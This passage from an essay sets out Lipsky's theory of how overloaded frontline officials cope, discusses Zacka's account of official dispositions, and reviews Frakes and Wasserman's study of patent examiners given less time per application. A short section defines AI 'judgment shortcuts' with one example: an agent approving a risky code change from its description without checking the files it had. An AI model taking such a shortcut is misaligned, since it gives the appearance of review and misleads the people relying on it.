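# Coping routines of overloaded frontline officials and judgment shortcuts in AI systems

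## Why do overloaded officials simplify their work?

Street-level bureaucracy is a term from political science for schools, police forces, welfare offices, lower courts and similar agencies, whose staff deal with the public in person and decide case by case what each person gets. Michael Lipsky, an American political scientist, began to build a theory around the term in 1969. He held that such staff nearly always have more work than they can do properly, that they cope by simplifying it, and that their simplifications become the policy that the public receives. The theory is about people in public offices, but it may also apply to AI systems, now that companies and governments give them work that calls for judgment while limiting how much they spend on each judgment.

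### The officials and their discretion

In *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, Lipsky (1980) defines street-level bureaucrats as public employees who interact directly with citizens in their work and have substantial discretion in how they do it, meaning they can choose what to do where the rules do not settle the case. A police officer decides whom to arrest and whose offence to overlook, and a teacher decides, in effect, which pupils are teachable. Prison guards could report an inmate for "silent insolence", and the guard decided what counted as a dirty look. Discretion varies, and an officer who handles gun permits has little of it. Lipsky accepts that his analysis is less informative about such jobs.

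Adding rules does not reliably reduce discretion. Welfare regulations were so long, and changed so often, that staff could follow only the basics. No police officer could make an arrest for every infraction seen in a working day. Someone who cannot apply all the rules has to choose which ones to apply. Lipsky describes a rule that Boston's housing authority adopted in December 1968, under federal pressure to integrate its projects racially. Staff were to offer applicants places only in the three projects with the highest vacancy ratios. Employees who wanted to keep favouring elderly white tenants told them how to qualify as emergencies, read the exceptions generously and let other people's files go missing. They could do this partly because the office had too many applications for anyone to run proper controls.

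Lipsky argues that frontline discretion survives because the tasks require it. Many situations are too complicated to reduce to instructions, and the public wants judges and teachers to respond to the particular person in front of them. Some later commentators have argued that managers ended this discretion with procedures, budgets and surveillance. *Street Level Bureaucracy and the Corrupted World of Management* uses Lipsky's work to dispute their view, since he had already challenged the idea that modern management can make public services run as smoothly as a machine.

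### From three pressures to five

*Toward a Theory of Street-Level Bureaucracy* (Lipsky, 1969), a political science conference paper, presented an early, narrower version of the theory that concentrated on police officers, teachers and lower-court judges. Lipsky traced their habits to inadequate resources, physical or psychological threat, and expectations that were ambiguous, contradictory or out of reach. The paper already contained the theory's central idea that officials under these pressures develop routines and mental simplifications that save time and ease their anxiety about whether they are deciding well.

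By 1980 Lipsky had extended the argument to social workers, legal aid lawyers, health workers and others. He now treated threat as one source of stress among several, and listed growing demand and the difficulty of measuring performance separately. He also gave more weight to the fact that clients cannot go elsewhere, which in 1969 he had mentioned as a common feature of these jobs but not one of primary importance. These changes made the theory apply to more jobs, since danger may explain a patrol officer's manner but explains much less about a legal aid office.

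Lipsky (2010) added a closing chapter on management to *Street-Level Bureaucracy, 30th Anniversary Edition*. In the first edition, he wrote that it is virtually impossible to hold frontline staff accountable by bureaucratic means for the quality of their discretionary work. According to the publisher, he maintains in the expanded edition that public managers have since found ways to bring frontline work closer to agency goals. His diagnosis otherwise changed little. Brodkin (2012), in *Reflections on Street-Level Bureaucracy*, observed that the term "street-level bureaucracy" had entered the language of organisational and policy research.

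### The working conditions

The most obvious reason is that these officials have too many cases and too little time. Legal aid lawyers with 80 to 100 current clients might be working actively for only a dozen or so. An observer of one criminal court found that it handled 72 percent of its cases in a minute or less. Lipsky adds that although all decision-makers have limited information, officials elsewhere can at least sometimes consider whether finding out more would be worth the effort. Street-level bureaucrats often have to act before they can do even that. If he is right, they take many shortcuts without having had time to work out whether those shortcuts are worthwhile.

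Lipsky doubts that hiring more staff would solve the overload, because he thinks demand for a free public service tends to rise until it has used up the supply. He compares this to the Long Island Expressway, the congested road into New York City. Engineers added lanes, which attracted more drivers, and commuting times went back to what they had been, with more cars on the road.

He explains that people ask for what they think they can get. Demand, in his sense, exists only where there is somebody to receive it, so making a service more visible or convenient brings out requests that nobody had recorded before. When Boston opened small city halls in its neighbourhoods, complaints requesting city services rose by a third. New York publicised its emergency telephone number and later had to campaign for people to use it less. The effect can also distort the apparent pattern of need. Boston's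 schools had special classes for pupils they called retarded but not for emotionally disturbed pupils. In one year they assigned 4,000 pupils to those classes and classified only 70 as emotionally disturbed, although the two conditions were about equally common in the population.

Hiring another official may do little to lighten the workload of the others. Suppose a welfare office hires another social worker. Each colleague hands over some clients, but mostly from inactive files that nobody was getting to. Everyone still has as many active clients as before, so the office sees more people without giving each of them more time. In a school of 300 pupils with classes of thirty, one more teacher reduces the average class to about twenty-seven. Teachers will welcome this, but their job will stay much the same.

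Lipsky concludes from this that any imaginable increase in resources will reproduce the old quality of service at a higher volume. His evidence for this very strong claim is uneven. The Boston and New York examples count requests and make a good case that requests follow supply, but they do not measure whether quality fell back to its earlier level. For that he relies on the caseload reasoning and on scattered observations, such as the report that courts with more judges may become more tolerant of lawyers' delays. He also allows that very small caseloads, such as ten pupils to a class or fifteen clients to a lawyer, might make a difference, but he thinks it politically unrealistic to fund them outside pilot programmes.

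These agencies also have conflicting goals. Police officers are expected to keep order and enforce the law, and welfare offices are expected to support people while discouraging them from depending on support. Often legislators could not resolve the conflict and passed it down to the agency. Almost every such job also involves a conflict between treating people as individuals and getting through the queue. Conflicting goals give officials very little guidance on what to leave out when they cannot do everything.

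The agency also can't easily tell how well the official has chosen. If a job training programme places 40 percent of its trainees in work, that could be an excellent or a poor result, depending on how hard they were to employ, and nobody knows how many would have found work anyway. A rise in arrests may reflect better policing, more crime or a change in where patrols go. Agencies therefore count what they can, such as cases closed or home visits made. These monthly figures don't distinguish careful interviews from hasty ones, but staff adjust their behaviour to what is counted.

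In a market, dissatisfied customers might signal poor service by leaving, but most clients of street-level bureaucracies cannot leave. Some are under arrest. Others formally volunteer, but a person without income has no real alternative to applying for welfare, and the poorer people are, the more of these agencies they depend on. An agency with more applicants than it can serve loses nothing when one of them gives up. Lipsky compares this with private medical practice, where doctors may also neglect patients when doctors are scarce but become far more attentive when patients can go to someone else. Clients have some leverage because they can take up an official's time or withhold cooperation, but they can rarely use it to change how the office works.

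These conditions reinforce one another. A shortage of resources means officials cannot do everything, vague goals and weak measurement leave them to decide what to omit, and clients who cannot go elsewhere can do little about the result. Lipsky concedes that most of the conditions follow to some degree from his definition of the job, which makes it harder to treat the theory as a discovery. But the theory can be tested, because he expects behaviour to differ where the conditions are absent, for example in a legal aid office that limits each lawyer to four or five cases at a time. His book cannot settle whether workload in particular produces the habits he describes.

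### Three responses to an impossible job

The central problem for Lipsky is that officials try to do a good job in some way, but the job is "in a sense impossible to do in ideal terms". Most do not claim to do it perfectly but say they are doing what they can in the circumstances, and he thinks we can generally believe them. Those who cannot keep feeling adequate tend to leave, so those who remain have found some way to live with the gap between the ideal and what they can deliver, and Lipsky describes three such ways.

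Overloaded officials develop habits that limit demand, stretch the available time and secure clients' cooperation, such as rationing services, favouring promising cases and adopting other people's judgments. Such a habit is a coping routine, which is a repeated way of working that makes an unmanageable workload manageable, whether or not it serves the people concerned.

Overloaded officials can also lower or narrow their idea of the job. A public defender who cannot prepare every case for trial picks a few to fight, settles the rest, and then judges their own work by those few. A police officer may come to see the job as keeping the neighbourhood calm, so that ignoring a minor offence no longer feels like neglect. Others deny that they have any choice. Saying "it's the law" protects them from the client's pressure and from the thought that they might have done more. Officials hold these private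 definitions rigidly because doing so relieves strain. Supervisors who still believe in the original job may not know that anyone has revised it.

Finally, officials adjust how they see their clients. If they believe some people are undeserving or beyond help, they can give them less without seeing it as a failure. Lipsky notes that opposite explanations can serve this purpose. A teacher may think that a pupil is lazy, or that the pupil's upbringing has made learning impossible, and either belief implies that the teaching is not at fault. Both explanations may contain some truth, which is partly why officials keep believing them.

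The three responses have to be consistent with one another, and Lipsky uses this to explain why bias is so persistent among people who see evidence against it every day. A teacher who gives most of her time to a few pupils needs a view of teaching that makes this seem reasonable and a view of the other pupils that makes it seem harmless. Contrary evidence about one child therefore threatens her way of working as well as her opinion of that child. Lipsky had argued in 1969 that officials would simplify even in a society without racial or class stereotypes, because they need categories to get through the work. Stereotypes are just the most readily available categories. Clients then see bigotry where officials see a neutral necessity, and both are partly right. On this account, an agency that forbids a particular bias without reducing the workload should expect that bias to return or another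 to replace it.

### Why routines add up to policy

Lipsky sees these routines as a way of making policy, not as a failure to carry it out. A law on welfare or schooling reaches people only through thousands of small decisions. If officials make those decisions by routine, the routine determines who gets what, within the limits that legislators and managers have set. For example, one legal aid office officially accepts only emergencies. Another in the same city is open to everyone, but its lawyers informally give their time to the most urgent cases, so a client with an ordinary problem gets much the same help from both offices.

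The result may contradict the organisation's aims, even if nobody opposes those aims. In the late 1960s American life insurance companies announced that they would invest in poor black neighbourhoods. Their staff processed the loan applications in the usual way, which favoured applicants who could have obtained credit anyway.

Lipsky accepts that no office could work without routine, but he objects to the amount. An agency has a wide range of choice between the least routine it needs to function and the most it could impose. How readily an official considers a fact that does not fit the category is also open to choice.

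### Some terms for AI systems

A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce text in response to text. Developers measure its work and cost in tokens, which are units of text roughly the length of a short word or part of one. The context window is the maximum amount of text the model can take into account at once, so a long case file may not fit. Many models also do intermediate work before they answer. The amount of this work is called reasoning effort, and the user or developer may set it or leave it to the model. An agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a search engine or a file system, to carry out a task over many steps. Each step uses more tokens. In one common kind of training, developers give the model's outputs a score, called the training reward, and the model becomes more likely to produce outputs that score well.

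AI systems already do work that requires discretion. Online platforms use them to judge whether a post breaks a rule against harassment. AI developers have them grade other models' answers where there is no answer key. Software companies use agents to review code changes, and an agent may open many of the surrounding files before it approves a change, or very few. An AI system takes a judgment shortcut when it uses a less thorough procedure than the case calls for, though it could have used the better one. For example, an agent takes a shortcut if it approves a risky change based on the written description when it had the files and resources to check the change itself.

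## Which coping routines did Lipsky describe, and how does each work?

Most of the coping routines Lipsky describes save officials time or trouble, and the rest help them accept what they have left undone. He illustrates the routines with cases from American cities in the 1960s and 1970s, many from other researchers' fieldwork. The cases are better evidence of how a routine works than of how common it was.

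### Rationing

Rationing means limiting how much service people get, either openly or by making the service harder to obtain. An agency rations openly when it closes an office or narrows the rules on who qualifies. But these services are free by definition, so officials can rarely raise the price when too many people apply. In *Rationing Services*, a chapter of his book, Lipsky explains the burdens people face instead.

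Some of the costs of applying are financial. An applicant may have to travel to another agency for records, pay a babysitter, or lose wages because the office opens only during working hours. Agencies can reduce these costs by opening in the evening or providing child care, so the choice of office hours also affects who applies.

More often people lose time. Officials keep clients in a queue so that they don't have to wait for the next one themselves. In the lower courts, fifty to a hundred defendants typically had to be there when the session began, and nobody told them when their cases would come up. The judge might first take people from the lock-up, then those whose lawyers had to be elsewhere, then cases in which police officers were waiting to testify. After a day of waiting, a defendant might decide that contesting a minor charge wasn't worth the trouble.

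People with appointments don't have to sit in a waiting room, but they still have to wait for help. In one legal services programme, about 40 percent of eligible clients who were given an appointment for the following week did not keep it. Some may have solved the problem in the meantime. Lipsky thinks it just as likely that others couldn't come, weren't organised enough to, or took the delay as a sign that the office would not help. An agency that assumes the people who drop out needed the least help is therefore guessing. The opposite may be true, because someone who waits patiently for months may be managing well enough to wait.

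Officials can also limit demand by controlling what people know. They may tell favoured clients how to work the system and leave the others to struggle with the jargon. Lipsky cites a Detroit survey in which barely 1 percent of residents said they needed a lawyer for a family matter, although about 40 percent of clients at legal aid and neighbourhood law offices had first come about one. He takes this as further evidence that demand follows supply. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the first figure is a share of all residents and the second is a share of law office clients, and 1 percent of residents could be enough to keep a small office very busy.

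Some procedures discourage applicants by humiliating them. Women who applied for Aid to Families with Dependent Children, then the main American cash benefit for poor families, sometimes had to see lawyers and agree to help prosecute the children's father. Many feared losing whatever support he already gave them, and many who were eligible never finished their applications. Kindness can also hide rationing. A study of walk-in mental health clinics found that applicants were at first satisfied with almost any response if the atmosphere was comfortable, so an agency can satisfy people while giving them very little.

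Officials can use even a rule that protects clients to ration their services. Boston's housing inspectors had to try more than once to reach a person who had complained. Some became adept at phoning when the person was unlikely to be home, or failed to turn up on time. They could drop the case after finding nobody home three times. An inspector who did this had still followed the rule, and anyone checking the file would conclude that the complainant had been hard to reach.

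Lipsky argues that officials and their managers usually know that such obstacles reduce demand, whatever they say in public. His best evidence is a 1969 document in which New York City's budget bureau proposed ways to save close to $100 million on welfare. Most of the saving would come from lower allowances, but the bureau also proposed closing seven outreach centres. It expected the closures to lengthen the average wait between application and decision from two weeks to a month, the legal maximum, and thought the inconvenience might deter people who were only marginally eligible. The document is good evidence of what planners in one city intended, but it cannot show that an inspector or a receptionist shares that motive. For frontline staff, Lipsky mostly infers the motive from the result.

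New York tightened its controls again in 1976. The acceptance rate for new applicants reportedly fell by half, and the city ended 18,000 cases a month. Half of those who lost their benefits had missed a recertification interview, left a mailed questionnaire unanswered or failed to verify school attendance. Some may no longer have qualified, but the city had not established that.

### Creaming

Creaming means choosing the cases most likely to count as successes by the organisation's measures. Lipsky, quoted in Eide's *How to Segment Social Services*, writes that overloaded officials often pick clients who "seem most likely to succeed in terms of bureaucratic success criteria". He expects them to do this even when the rules promise everyone an equal chance or policies favour people with poor prospects.

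Success measures encourage creaming because they usually record how a case ended, not how hard it was. Suppose a job training programme has 300 applicants for 100 places and reports the share of its trainees who find work. Staff can raise that share by teaching better, which is slow and uncertain, or they can raise it on the first day by admitting the applicants who look nearly ready for a job. The annual report could look the same either way, and it would not include the 200 rejected applicants.

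Staff can only cream if they have people to turn away. While drug treatment centres were few, they could impose strict residential requirements. In the early 1970s new funding created more centres just as the number of drug users was starting to fall. As Lipsky tells it, competition for clients led the centres to accept people they would earlier have judged too difficult to help. The centres also needed high numbers, so they relaxed their attendance rules, and someone who did not really live at a centre might still count as filling a bed.

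Officials may prefer promising cases even when nobody measures their results. Lipsky mentions social workers who preferred handling child abuse to child neglect, although abuse is the more repellent offence. They probably did so because abuse cases responded better to their efforts, while neglectful parents were typically passive and changed little.

Eide, who writes for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative American think tank, defends creaming as a feature of a well-designed system. He argues that moderately needy people can take as much effort as the neediest, because society expects more of them, and that capable staff are easier to recruit if they have some say over whom they serve. He also thinks conscientious pupils in poor neighbourhoods lose out when their teachers spend most of the day on disruptive classmates. Critics of charter schools, publicly funded but run independently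 of the local school district, say they get good results by attracting motivated families and easing out difficult children. Eide replies that motivated families deserve a school designed for them.

This is a reasonable case for offering separate services to different people and saying so. It is a much weaker case for the creaming that Lipsky describes, in which officials privately select applicants for a service that has promised equal access. Rejected applicants have no separate school or programme to go to, and may not know that anyone made a choice.

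### Categorising

Categorising means treating a person as an instance of a standard type and looking only for the facts that the type requires. Lipsky's most detailed evidence comes from Carl Hosticka, who studied lawyers' interviews with clients at two legal services offices. These lawyers seemed unlikely to categorise people because they tended to see themselves as champions of the underdog and their profession's norms called on them to treat each case individually.

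According to Lipsky, the lawyers began with a general intake form and then turned to a longer one that the office secretary had picked as most likely to be relevant. The lawyers kept bringing clients back to the form when they tried to tell the story in their own way. In an average interview of 35 minutes, the lawyers interrupted 10.4 times and the clients 3.8 times. Hosticka also found that 94 percent of the lawyers' utterances served to control the topic. Four-fifths of those were questions, and one question in five was leading.

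The secretary had already decided the type of case before the lawyer heard the story. Suppose a client is being evicted because she fell behind on rent when her employer withheld her wages. A lawyer who works through the eviction form may complete it without hearing about the employer. The file will then look like an ordinary eviction and give the lawyer one more reason to believe that eviction clients are all alike. Lipsky calls this a self-fulfilling prophecy. He accepts that most clients probably have much in common, but an office that searches this way is unlikely to find the ones who don't.

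Hosticka's figures measure who controlled the conversation. Judging the harm would require knowing how many clients had an unusual problem that the lawyer missed. The figures are not evidence that the lawyers were short of time, and Lipsky notes that officials steer conversations like this even when nobody is waiting. The routine may also have reduced favouritism, since a standard procedure can leave less room for it than a free conversation. Lawyers who kept to the form made few distinctions between clients as people, except for those who were unusually uncooperative or unusually good at helping with their own cases.

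Categories can also help to produce the behaviour that officials expect, or the appearance of it. If police officers watch black teenagers more closely than other people, they will arrest more of them, and the arrest figures will seem to justify the closer watch even if the teenagers behave no differently from anyone else. An officer who approaches people with open suspicion may provoke the hostility he was looking for. Better record-keeping would expose the first error but not the second, because in the second the officer changes how the other person acts.

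Officials then defend the category with a story about a past client. Lipsky suggests that the more they need to cope with uncertainty about their decisions, the more they will rely on such stories. One memorable case can outweigh many ordinary ones that count against the belief, especially among colleagues who share it.

### Protecting time and passing decisions on

Work arrives unevenly, so officials try to keep some time in reserve. After dealing with a call, police officers might catch up on paperwork before reporting back, and dispatchers tacitly allowed it. People generally accept that police departments and emergency rooms need spare capacity, but welfare offices get no such allowance. A welfare worker who finishes an interview early is given another one, and so has reason to make the interview last. Lipsky cites staff at the Roxbury Multi-Service Center who drew out their interviews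 to postpone the next client and arranged home visits to escape intake duty.

Lipsky thinks laziness explains little of why officials hold back some of their time, though he does not deny that some are lazy. Officials have no other protection against extra assignments, and they need the time for paperwork and for days when a colleague is ill. But managers and clients see only an official who appears to have time to spare.

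Officials also avoid arguments by making decisions when the client is not there. In Massachusetts, school staff had to meet with parents to plan the education of children with special needs. The staff often met privately first, and Lipsky infers that they did so to present a united front. Boston's housing inspectors had to give tenants a copy of the violations they found, but not the later report on what the inspectors had done about them. A tenant might be pleased with the visit without learning that the inspector had decided to take no legal action.

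An official can also save effort by screening, which means letting a more junior employee exercise discretion in the official's place. Receptionists and clerks are there to give information and direct people to the right desk, but they also judge who should persist and who might as well go home.

The political theorist Bernardo Zacka gives an example in *When the State Meets the Street* (2017) from his eight months as a volunteer receptionist at an antipoverty agency in the north-eastern United States. On his first morning he had to turn away everyone without an appointment, because the case managers who handled applications were already at full capacity. Early that afternoon, a case manager whose client had not appeared told him to come and see her if someone arrived without an appointment and he thought they needed help. He had been there for a few hours, and his impression of the people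 in the waiting room could now determine which of them saw a case manager that day.

Rubber-stamping means adopting someone else's judgment without making one's own. Lipsky includes it among the ways officials conserve their resources, since it saves them an independent assessment. If a judge signed whatever sentence the probation officer recommended, the defendant would believe that two people had considered the case when only one had. Agreement alone does not prove rubber-stamping, because a judge who had studied the file might have reached the same conclusion. To tell the difference, a supervisor would have to find out what the judge had read.

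Referral means sending the client to another worker or office. Often this is right, because the other person knows more about the problem. It also relieves the first official of a difficult case, and an agency can build that relief into its organisation. Lipsky asks why city schools should leave communication with Spanish-speaking pupils to the Spanish teachers and the Hispanic staff when those pupils make up much of the school. The arrangement excuses the other teachers from learning to speak to many of their own students, even though it looks like sensible specialisation. He makes a similar complaint about police community relations specialists, because having them can lead the rest of the force to think that the treatment of minorities is no longer their concern.

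### Making the job feel manageable

Other routines change how the official sees the job or the client without changing the workload. For example, a teacher who has privately redefined the job as helping a few pupils gets reassurance from them. Lipsky sees the teacher's pet as an obedient child who also confirms that the teacher can teach. This benefits only the teacher and those few pupils, and parents have no chance to object because the teacher has not announced the new goal.

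Whole professions can find this kind of relief in a theory. Lipsky thinks that schools and prisons adopted medical explanations of behaviour partly because doctors had prestige and partly because the explanations simplified the work. If staff regard a disruptive pupil as ill, they have a definite problem to treat and need not ask whether the school has contributed to it. Lipsky accepts that some behaviour has physical causes, but he is suspicious of why the explanation became so popular among people who were not doctors.

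Blaming the client and rationing reinforce each other. When a client misses an appointment, an official can blame a lack of interest and avoid considering that an earlier interview may have discouraged the client. On that view, the 40 percent of legal services clients who failed to appear showed that they did not much need a lawyer. The belief protects the appointment system from criticism, and the system keeps producing missed appointments that seem to support the belief. Lipsky does not want officials to treat clients as having no responsibility for themselves, since that would leave clients no way to improve their situation. He observes that some officials manage to keep in mind the client's responsibility, the client's circumstances and their own ability to help, and he considers this an important measure of the service.

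Officials may deny having discretion by claiming that the rules leave them no choice, either as a tactic to end an argument or because they sincerely believe it. Lipsky points out that in both cases it matters little whether staff normally follow the rules, as long as they have rules to point to.

Sometimes the agency makes the claim true by removing the caseworkers' discretion. In the late 1960s the welfare rights movement pressed caseworkers to approve large numbers of special grants for furniture and other items. Welfare departments throughout the country responded by abolishing these discretionary grants. Caseworkers lost a way to help people, but they no longer had to choose between helping a client and controlling the department's spending.

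### Zacka's three dispositions

Zacka gives a different account of how officials narrow their role. He holds that they ought to be efficient, fair, responsive to individual needs and respectful, and that these demands often conflict. Under daily pressure, many officials settle into what he calls a reductive disposition, a habitual way of seeing cases and their own role that takes in only part of what the job requires. He describes three. The indifferent official disengages and withdraws behind "allegedly inflexible rules and procedures", in the words of a review of the book in LSE Review of Books (2018). The enforcer is preoccupied with authority and discipline, and the caregiver with the needs of the person at the counter.

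Zacka felt drawn to all three on his first morning at the agency, when a man with two screaming children shouted at him. He thought of dropping everything else to help the man, although that would have been hard on the people who had stayed calm. He also wanted to put the man in his place. Instead, he stared at him blankly, said he was just doing his job, and moved on. At the time he believed he had no choice. The case manager's offer that afternoon gave him some, and he found that saying he was just doing his job would hide the fact that he had it.

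Zacka and Lipsky largely agree that officials shrink the job because they lack the means to do all of it, and that this brings them relief. They differ over what shrinks. Lipsky mostly describes practices and the beliefs that justify them, whereas Zacka is concerned with what officials notice in the first place. An official who no longer sees that a case raises a question of fairness will not weigh fairness, however well he reasons about the considerations he does see.

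The caregiver is the hardest of Zacka's types to explain as a response to workload. Someone who drops everything for one client saves no time and may end the day further behind. The caregiver gains freedom from conflicting demands, since only one of them now seems to matter. Lipsky describes a similar figure, the public defender who fights a few cases and settles the rest, but that lawyer gets through the caseload. Zacka stresses that officials can fall into these dispositions while remaining dedicated, competent and within their authority. He thinks they can resist doing so with help from colleagues and managers.

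Zacka's account better explains why conscientious people do this, but Lipsky's is easier to check. An observer can count interruptions, missed appointments or dropped inspections and see which clients lost out, but would find it much harder to tell what an official has stopped noticing.

### Necessary routine and excess

No office could work without routine, so Lipsky has to distinguish acceptable routines from harmful ones. At best, he writes, officials invent "benign modes of mass processing" that let them treat the public more or less fairly and successfully. At worst, they give in to favouritism and stereotyping, which serve the official or the agency. He therefore judges routines partly by whose purposes they serve, but he also applies more specific standards to some of them.

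Lipsky doesn't object to queues as such. People may accept a two-hour wait for a tetanus injection in an emergency room if they can see that more serious cases are going first, but the same wait to hand in a driving licence form would infuriate them. He regards waiting as excessive when it is longer than people generally expect for that service, when it breaks an agreement such as an appointment, or when favoured clients get in sooner. A routine can increase trust if it makes the service predictable. He quotes a public defender who advised colleagues to promise a client a visit in two weeks and keep the promise, rather than say "tomorrow" and not appear.

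Lipsky distinguishes two habits of thought, simplifications and stereotypes. A simplification is a mental shortcut that stands for something more complicated, and every official needs some. A stereotype is a simplification that people strongly believe even though it is prejudicial and describes the group inaccurately. Lipsky wants officials' simplifications to fit the requirements of the job. By that standard, a lawyer may sensibly start an interview with questions that most tenants need to answer, but assuming that tenants who fall behind with the rent are irresponsible does not help the lawyer establish what happened.

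Narrowing an agency's goals may be justified too. A school that puts reading first may achieve things that a school with vaguer aims cannot. Lipsky judges such a choice by whether the school is open about it and clear about what is lost, and whether it was right to give up the other goals. A teacher who has privately decided to concentrate on six pupils fails on openness even if the six do very well.

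These standards require a lot of judgment and are hardest to apply when a routine helps the client. The book's publisher, the Russell Sage Foundation, acknowledges in its summary that coping strategies occasionally do so. For example, judges and prosecutors may consider how bad the prisons are when deciding on charges and sentences, although officially they should not. The defendant benefits, and many people would approve. Lipsky sympathises, but he notes that such leniency probably encouraged legislators to pass mandatory sentencing laws, which took the choice away from everyone. He also won't judge a favour only by its effect on the recipient. When Boston's housing staff steered favoured applicants into the better projects, they left fewer places there for everyone else on the list.

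## Does workload really cause these routines?

Lipsky's evidence comes from observation and case studies. Nearly all the offices he describes were overloaded, so he had few offices with lighter workloads to compare them with. The legal services lawyers who kept interrupting their clients may have done so because they were short of time, because they had learned to interview that way at law school, or because they assumed that poor clients had little useful to tell them.

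Comparing busy offices with quiet ones would not show whether workload causes these routines. A legal aid office that limits its lawyers to five cases each probably attracts lawyers who would be thorough anywhere. Workload can also result from how people work, since an official who investigates every case properly will fall behind and look overloaded.

To test whether workload causes these routines, researchers need officials whose workload changes for reasons unrelated to how they decide cases. It helps to follow the same officials before and after the change, because their character and training stay roughly the same. The cases must also stay comparable, and researchers have to rule out the effects of anything else that changed at the same time. They also need a measure of decision quality, because less work on a case does not necessarily mean a worse decision.

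### Patent examiners with less time

The US Patent Office comes close to providing these conditions, because examiners get fewer hours for each application every time they move up a grade. In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (2017), the law professors Frakes and Wasserman used these reductions to find out what examiners do when they have less time.

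Patent examiners are unusual street-level bureaucrats because they deal with applicants largely through letters and attorneys, and because nearly three-quarters of the applications came from what the office classes as large entities. But they decide individual cases with a good deal of discretion, and they complain of too little time. An examiner spends an average of 19 hours on an application, which has to cover reading it, searching for earlier inventions, writing to the applicant, answering the applicant's arguments and often interviewing the attorney. One examiner told consultants in 2010 that this was "not enough time to do a proper job on a case".

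Under American law, the applicant gets the patent unless the examiner gives reasons for refusing it. Therefore, an examiner who runs out of time before finding any reasons has to grant it.

Some grounds for rejecting a patent application take longer to establish than others. Suppose someone applies to patent a bicycle lock with a built-in alarm. The examiner can reject it as not new if she finds a single earlier document describing such a lock. If there isn't one, she may still be able to reject the lock as obvious, but she might have to find one document about the lock and another about the alarm, and explain why a competent engineer would have thought of combining them. Frakes and Wasserman predicted that examiners with less time would make fewer obviousness rejections and grant more patents. They thought hurried examiners were unlikely to write weak rejections instead, because a grant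 needs almost no justification, while a weak rejection invites a reply that the examiner must deal with later.

The hours depend on the technical field and on the examiner's pay grade, which ran from GS-7 to GS-14 in the main analysis. Each new grade cuts the hours by roughly 10 to 15 percent, because senior staff are expected to work faster. The last cut comes in two steps, because an examiner at GS-13 can gain partial authority to sign decisions before reaching GS-14. According to a 2014 working paper by Frakes and Wasserman, examiners may average their hours over several cases, but the office strongly encourages them to meet their quota every two weeks.

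The main analysis covers more than 1.1 million applications that about 9,000 examiners decided between 2002 and 2012. Frakes and Wasserman compared each examiner with herself at earlier grades, because a comparison of senior and junior staff might have picked up differences between people who win promotion and those who don't. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within small units that handle one technology, so examiners should receive much the same mix after promotion as before. The available checks support this, since examiners at different grades received similar shares of applications from large entities and from applicants who had already applied in Europe and Japan.

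The table shows the hours allowed in two fields and Frakes and Wasserman's estimated changes in grant rates, in percentage points relative to GS-7.

| Pay grade | Hours, artificial intelligence | Hours, compound tools | Change in grant rate | Change after controlling for experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GS-7 | 45.1 | 19.7 | – | – |
| GS-9 | 39.5 | 17.3 | +3.8 | +2.6 |
| GS-11 | 35.1 | 15.3 | +7.7 | +3.3 |
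| GS-12 | 31.6 | 13.8 | +11.5 | +4.9 |
| GS-13 | 27.5 | 12.0 | +14.8 | +6.6 |
| GS-13, partial authority | 25.3 | 11.0 | +16.8 | +8.4 |
| GS-14 | 23.4 | 10.2 | +18.6 | +10.3 |

Examiners granted 68 percent of applications overall, so even the lower estimate of 10.3 percentage points is a large change. Grant rates rose with promotion in all 37 technical fields that Frakes and Wasserman analyzed separately, although in a few fields the rate dipped after the first promotion.

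Examiners also scrutinised applications less. Obviousness made up about 45 percent of their rejections on average, and this share fell by about 5 points between GS-7 and GS-14, while other kinds of rejection levelled out. Frakes and Wasserman also measured what share of the earlier documents listed on each patent had been found by the examiner rather than supplied by the applicant. That share fell by 5 points, or by 2 after controlling for experience. They admit that this is a crude measure of searching, and it covers only applications that became patents.

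### Experience, supervision and pay

Promotion usually comes with experience, and examiners may grant more patents as the years pass regardless of promotion. Mark Lemley and Bhaven Sampat had found, in a sample of 10,000 applications, that more experienced examiners granted more patents. But they had no data on promotions, so they could not tell whether promotion or experience was responsible. Frakes and Wasserman could separate the two because examiners spend different lengths of time at the same grade. Their method works best for the higher grades, because only 16 percent of examiners stay at GS-7 for more than a year, compared with over three-quarters of those who reach GS-14.

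Frakes and Wasserman found that the grant rate jumped at each promotion and then fell if the examiner stayed at the new grade long enough. At GS-14, it had fallen by more than 5 points by the ninth year. Obviousness rejections dropped at promotion and recovered afterwards. They suggest that examiners gradually learn to build better rejections until the next promotion cuts into the time they need. If experience alone made examiners more generous, their grant rates should have kept rising between promotions.

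The two sets of estimates differ because experience is hard to isolate statistically. An examiner's experience is the current year minus the year she joined, so a model that controls for the person and the year cannot estimate a separate effect for every year of experience. Frakes and Wasserman got round this by grouping experience into two-year bands and assuming that examiners within a band are alike. This gave them the estimate of 10.3 points, compared with nearly 8 in their 2014 version.

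The lower figure, 10.4 points, is safer to quote. It is the increase Frakes and Wasserman found when they followed only the examiners who rose from GS-7 to GS-14 during the period. Yet *Comments on Examination Time Goals* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2017), a submission to the Patent Office, gave only the higher figure of roughly 19 points. It did warn in a footnote that separating experience from promotion is "a very challenging statistical exercise", especially at the lower grades.

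A more serious difficulty is that supervision also changes with promotion. A senior colleague must review examiners' decisions until they gain signing authority, part of it within GS-13 and the rest at GS-14. Examiners may therefore grant more at these stages simply because their decisions get less review. But grant rates had already risen at earlier promotions, when supervision did not formally change. Frakes and Wasserman cannot rule out that supervisors relaxed informally at those earlier stages.

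They give two reasons for doubting that shirking explains the pattern. The first is that obviousness rejections fell most, and they see no clear reason why a shirking examiner would neglect those in particular. This is unconvincing, because obviousness rejections take the most effort, so someone avoiding effort would probably drop them first. The second reason is better. For shirking to explain the pattern within each grade, supervisors would have to relax as soon as an examiner was promoted and then gradually become stricter over the following years.

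Higher pay is an unlikely explanation, because examiners also receive raises within a grade, and at GS-14 grant rates fell as examiners moved from the fifth pay step ($128,941) to the tenth ($147,900). The office also doesn't seem to promote examiners for high grant rates, since those who rose fastest had lower grant rates than those who rose slowly.

Frakes and Wasserman assume that examiners with enough time would usually decide correctly. To test whether the additional patents were worse, they looked at American patents whose inventors had also applied to the European and Japanese patent offices, which apply similar standards but spend more on each application. Both offices approved about 44 percent of this group. The approval rate was 7 percentage points lower for patents that examiners granted at GS-14 than for those granted at GS-7. The additional patents were therefore weaker than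 average, although Frakes and Wasserman accept that this does not prove them invalid.

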